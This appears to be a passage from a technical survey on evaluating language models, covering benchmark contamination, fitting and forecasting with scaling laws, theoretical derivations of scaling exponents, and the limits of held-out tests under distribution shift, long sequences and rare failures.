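*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not been fine-tuned, on 20 benchmarks. It gave each model several solved examples and a new question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

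When every reproduced question was counted as wrong, the ERNIE model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. It can also miss contamination, because a model may not reproduce word for word a question it trained on.

Another check is to change the questions slightly. On 89 programming tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% in their original form but 68.0% after changes to the requirements or starting code. This drop is weaker evidence of memorization than verbatim reproduction, because some of it may occur because the changed tasks are harder.

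### Forecasting loss with scaling laws

Held-out data measure a model that already exists. To predict the loss of a larger one, developers train many smaller models and fit a curve. For training in a single pass, the usual form is

R(P, D) = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. This form comes from a 2022 DeepMind study often called Chinchilla, after the model it introduced.

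*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted 245 runs from that study and obtained E = 1.817, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. For a model with the size and training data of Llama 2 7B, the three terms are 1.82, 0.18 and 0.07 nats, which add up to 2.07. Doubling the parameters would lower the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.015. These figures are only illustrative, because the constants depend on the text and the tokens.

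Training takes roughly 6PD arithmetic operations, so one can also find the P and D that minimize the predicted loss for a fixed number of operations. At the optimum, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the predicted loss as much as a 1% increase in data, which gives αA/P^α = βB/D^β. For 7 billion parameters, this equation gives about 140 billion tokens, in line with the earlier rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

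The term B/D^β measures how much the model has yet to learn because it has seen only D tokens. It is not the generalisation gap, since in a single pass every batch is new when the model first sees it, and the term therefore appears in the training loss as well. Finzi and colleagues note that the actual gap must shrink at least as fast as the training loss approaches E. Otherwise the gap would eventually dominate the test loss, which nobody has observed. Their compression bounds along the scaling frontier are an attempt to explain this theoretically.

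Recent work supports forecasting but finds that other formulas are more accurate than the standard additive one. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to runs that used little compute and used them to predict 112 runs that used much more. A formula that lets the effects of P and D interact had an average error of 0.60% of the loss, while the additive form's error was 3.9 times as large. The additive form did worst near the best ratio of data to parameters, the region developers care about most, where its error was 3.47%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* likewise finds that flexible regression methods fit the Chinchilla runs better, though a good fit to existing runs doesn't ensure a good forecast for much larger ones.

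Deciding how large a model to train is harder than forecasting its loss. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) finds that the additive form forecasts loss better than a simple power law, but that the model sizes derived from it are very sensitive to errors in the fitted constants. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) identifies one cause. If every run uses the same ratio c = D/P, the last two terms become A/P^α and (B/c^β)/P^β. When α and β are nearly equal, these terms have almost the same shape as functions of P, so the data determine the sum of the terms but not A and B separately. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another popular method, which fits a parabola to runs with equal budgets.

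Users mostly care about task scores, which do not always improve as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) documents scores that stay at chance for a long time, fall with scale or show no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to extrapolate from a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, so task scores are at least partly predictable.

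### Deriving the exponents

The fitted formula has no capacity term, but capacity arguments can lead to power laws of this kind. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, assume that the inputs lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside a much higher-dimensional space. The surface's dimension, q, is the data's intrinsic dimension and is unrelated to the model's width d.

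Suppose the correct output is a number that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. To approximate it to within ε, we can divide the surface into cells about ε wide and store one value for each. There are about ε^(−q) cells, so a network that does this needs about P = ε^(−q) parameters. The logarithm of its covering number is also about P, up to logarithmic factors. With squared loss and labels without noise, the expected error after training on m examples is then at most of order

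ε² + P/m = P^(−2/q) + P/m

The first term, the approximation error, falls as the network grows, and the second, the capacity term, rises. If data are plentiful, the first term dominates and the error falls as P^(−2/q). If we choose P to make the terms equal, P grows like m^(q/(q+2)) and the error falls as m^(−2/(q+2)). For rougher functions, whose output can change by as much as the distance between inputs raised to a power s below 1, the error falls as P^(−2s/q) in the first case and m^(−2s/(q+2s)) in the second.

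The intrinsic dimension, q, strongly affects these results. With q = 16, halving ε takes 65,536 times as many parameters, and the exponents are 0.125 for parameters and 0.111 for data. If the dimension of the whole input space replaced q, both exponents would be close to zero.

To test the prediction, Havrilla and Liao trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, short stories and database code. They estimated q from the distances between the token vectors in a trained model's last layer. The predicted exponents for data came within 0.02 of the measured ones, but the measured ones all lay between 0.1 and 0.15, so a constant guess of 0.125 would have been off by at most 0.025. The predictions correctly ranked the short stories as the easiest dataset to learn. The predicted exponents for model size were less accurate and too low.

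A larger problem is the irreducible loss E. Havrilla and Liao fit a straight line to the logarithm of the total loss, whereas the Chinchilla formula subtracts E first, which gives exponents of about 0.35. In Havrilla and Liao's theory, exponents that large would imply an intrinsic dimension of about 6 from the parameter term and 3.5 from the data term, but their estimates for text are mostly between 13 and 20. Their theorem also assumes independent examples and a smooth function without noise. It is an upper bound, so the actual error could fall faster. The theorem explains well how a power law can arise from capacity and approximation, but it is a weak basis for predicting the exponent.

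Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. A rough argument shows how these two rates could determine an exponent. If correlations fall as k^(−b) at distance k, they can be detected from D tokens only where they exceed sampling noise of about 1/√D, so only up to a distance of order D^(1/(2b)). If the remaining unpredictability falls as k^(−g) with context length k, the loss above its limit then falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

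Cagnetta and colleagues report that their formula, which has no adjustable constants, closely matches the results of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories and WikiText. They compute its inputs from the text itself, so the prediction does not depend on the size of the hypothesis class or the vectors of a trained model.

### Limits that tests and bounds share

A held-out test and a capacity bound both concern the average loss over a single data source. If 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind that never occurs in the test data, the error rate can be up to 10 points higher than the test error, however large the test set is. The new ImageNet images show that accuracy can drop by more than 10 points even when the collectors try to copy the original source. Zhu and colleagues propose collecting labelled examples from the new source. If the model did not depend on those examples, the compression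 penalty in their bound disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains, so the bound is the same as for a held-out test.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on familiar and unfamiliar versions of simple algorithmic tasks, such as sorting numbers. The difference in accuracy between the two versions was largest at intermediate difficulty, and it peaked on harder tasks for larger models. A comparison on easy questions alone could therefore miss most of the difference.

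In a 2025 experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues, perplexity rose enormously on sequences longer than those in training. One possible cause of such failures is that the model learns a separate vector for each position. Training never updates the vectors for positions beyond the training length, so they keep their random initial values. A test on short sequences can't detect this problem, and a bound computed from short sequences doesn't cover it.

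Errors can also build up when a model generates text. The usual loss measures each prediction after real preceding text, but in use the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Even if earlier mistakes don't make later ones more likely, a model with an error rate of 0.1% per token has only a 37% chance of generating 1,000 tokens without an error. The solution is to score complete answers, as Zhu and colleagues do. The theoretical sample-complexity results for chains of thought use the same approach. Each answer then counts as one example, however long it is.

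Averages can also hide rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing it. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million requests. Madras and colleagues describe Prompt Risk Control, a method that uses validation data to bound other features of the loss, such as the level that only the worst 5% of cases exceed. This is useful when some mistakes do far more harm than others, but the method can't detect a failure too rare to appear in the validation data.
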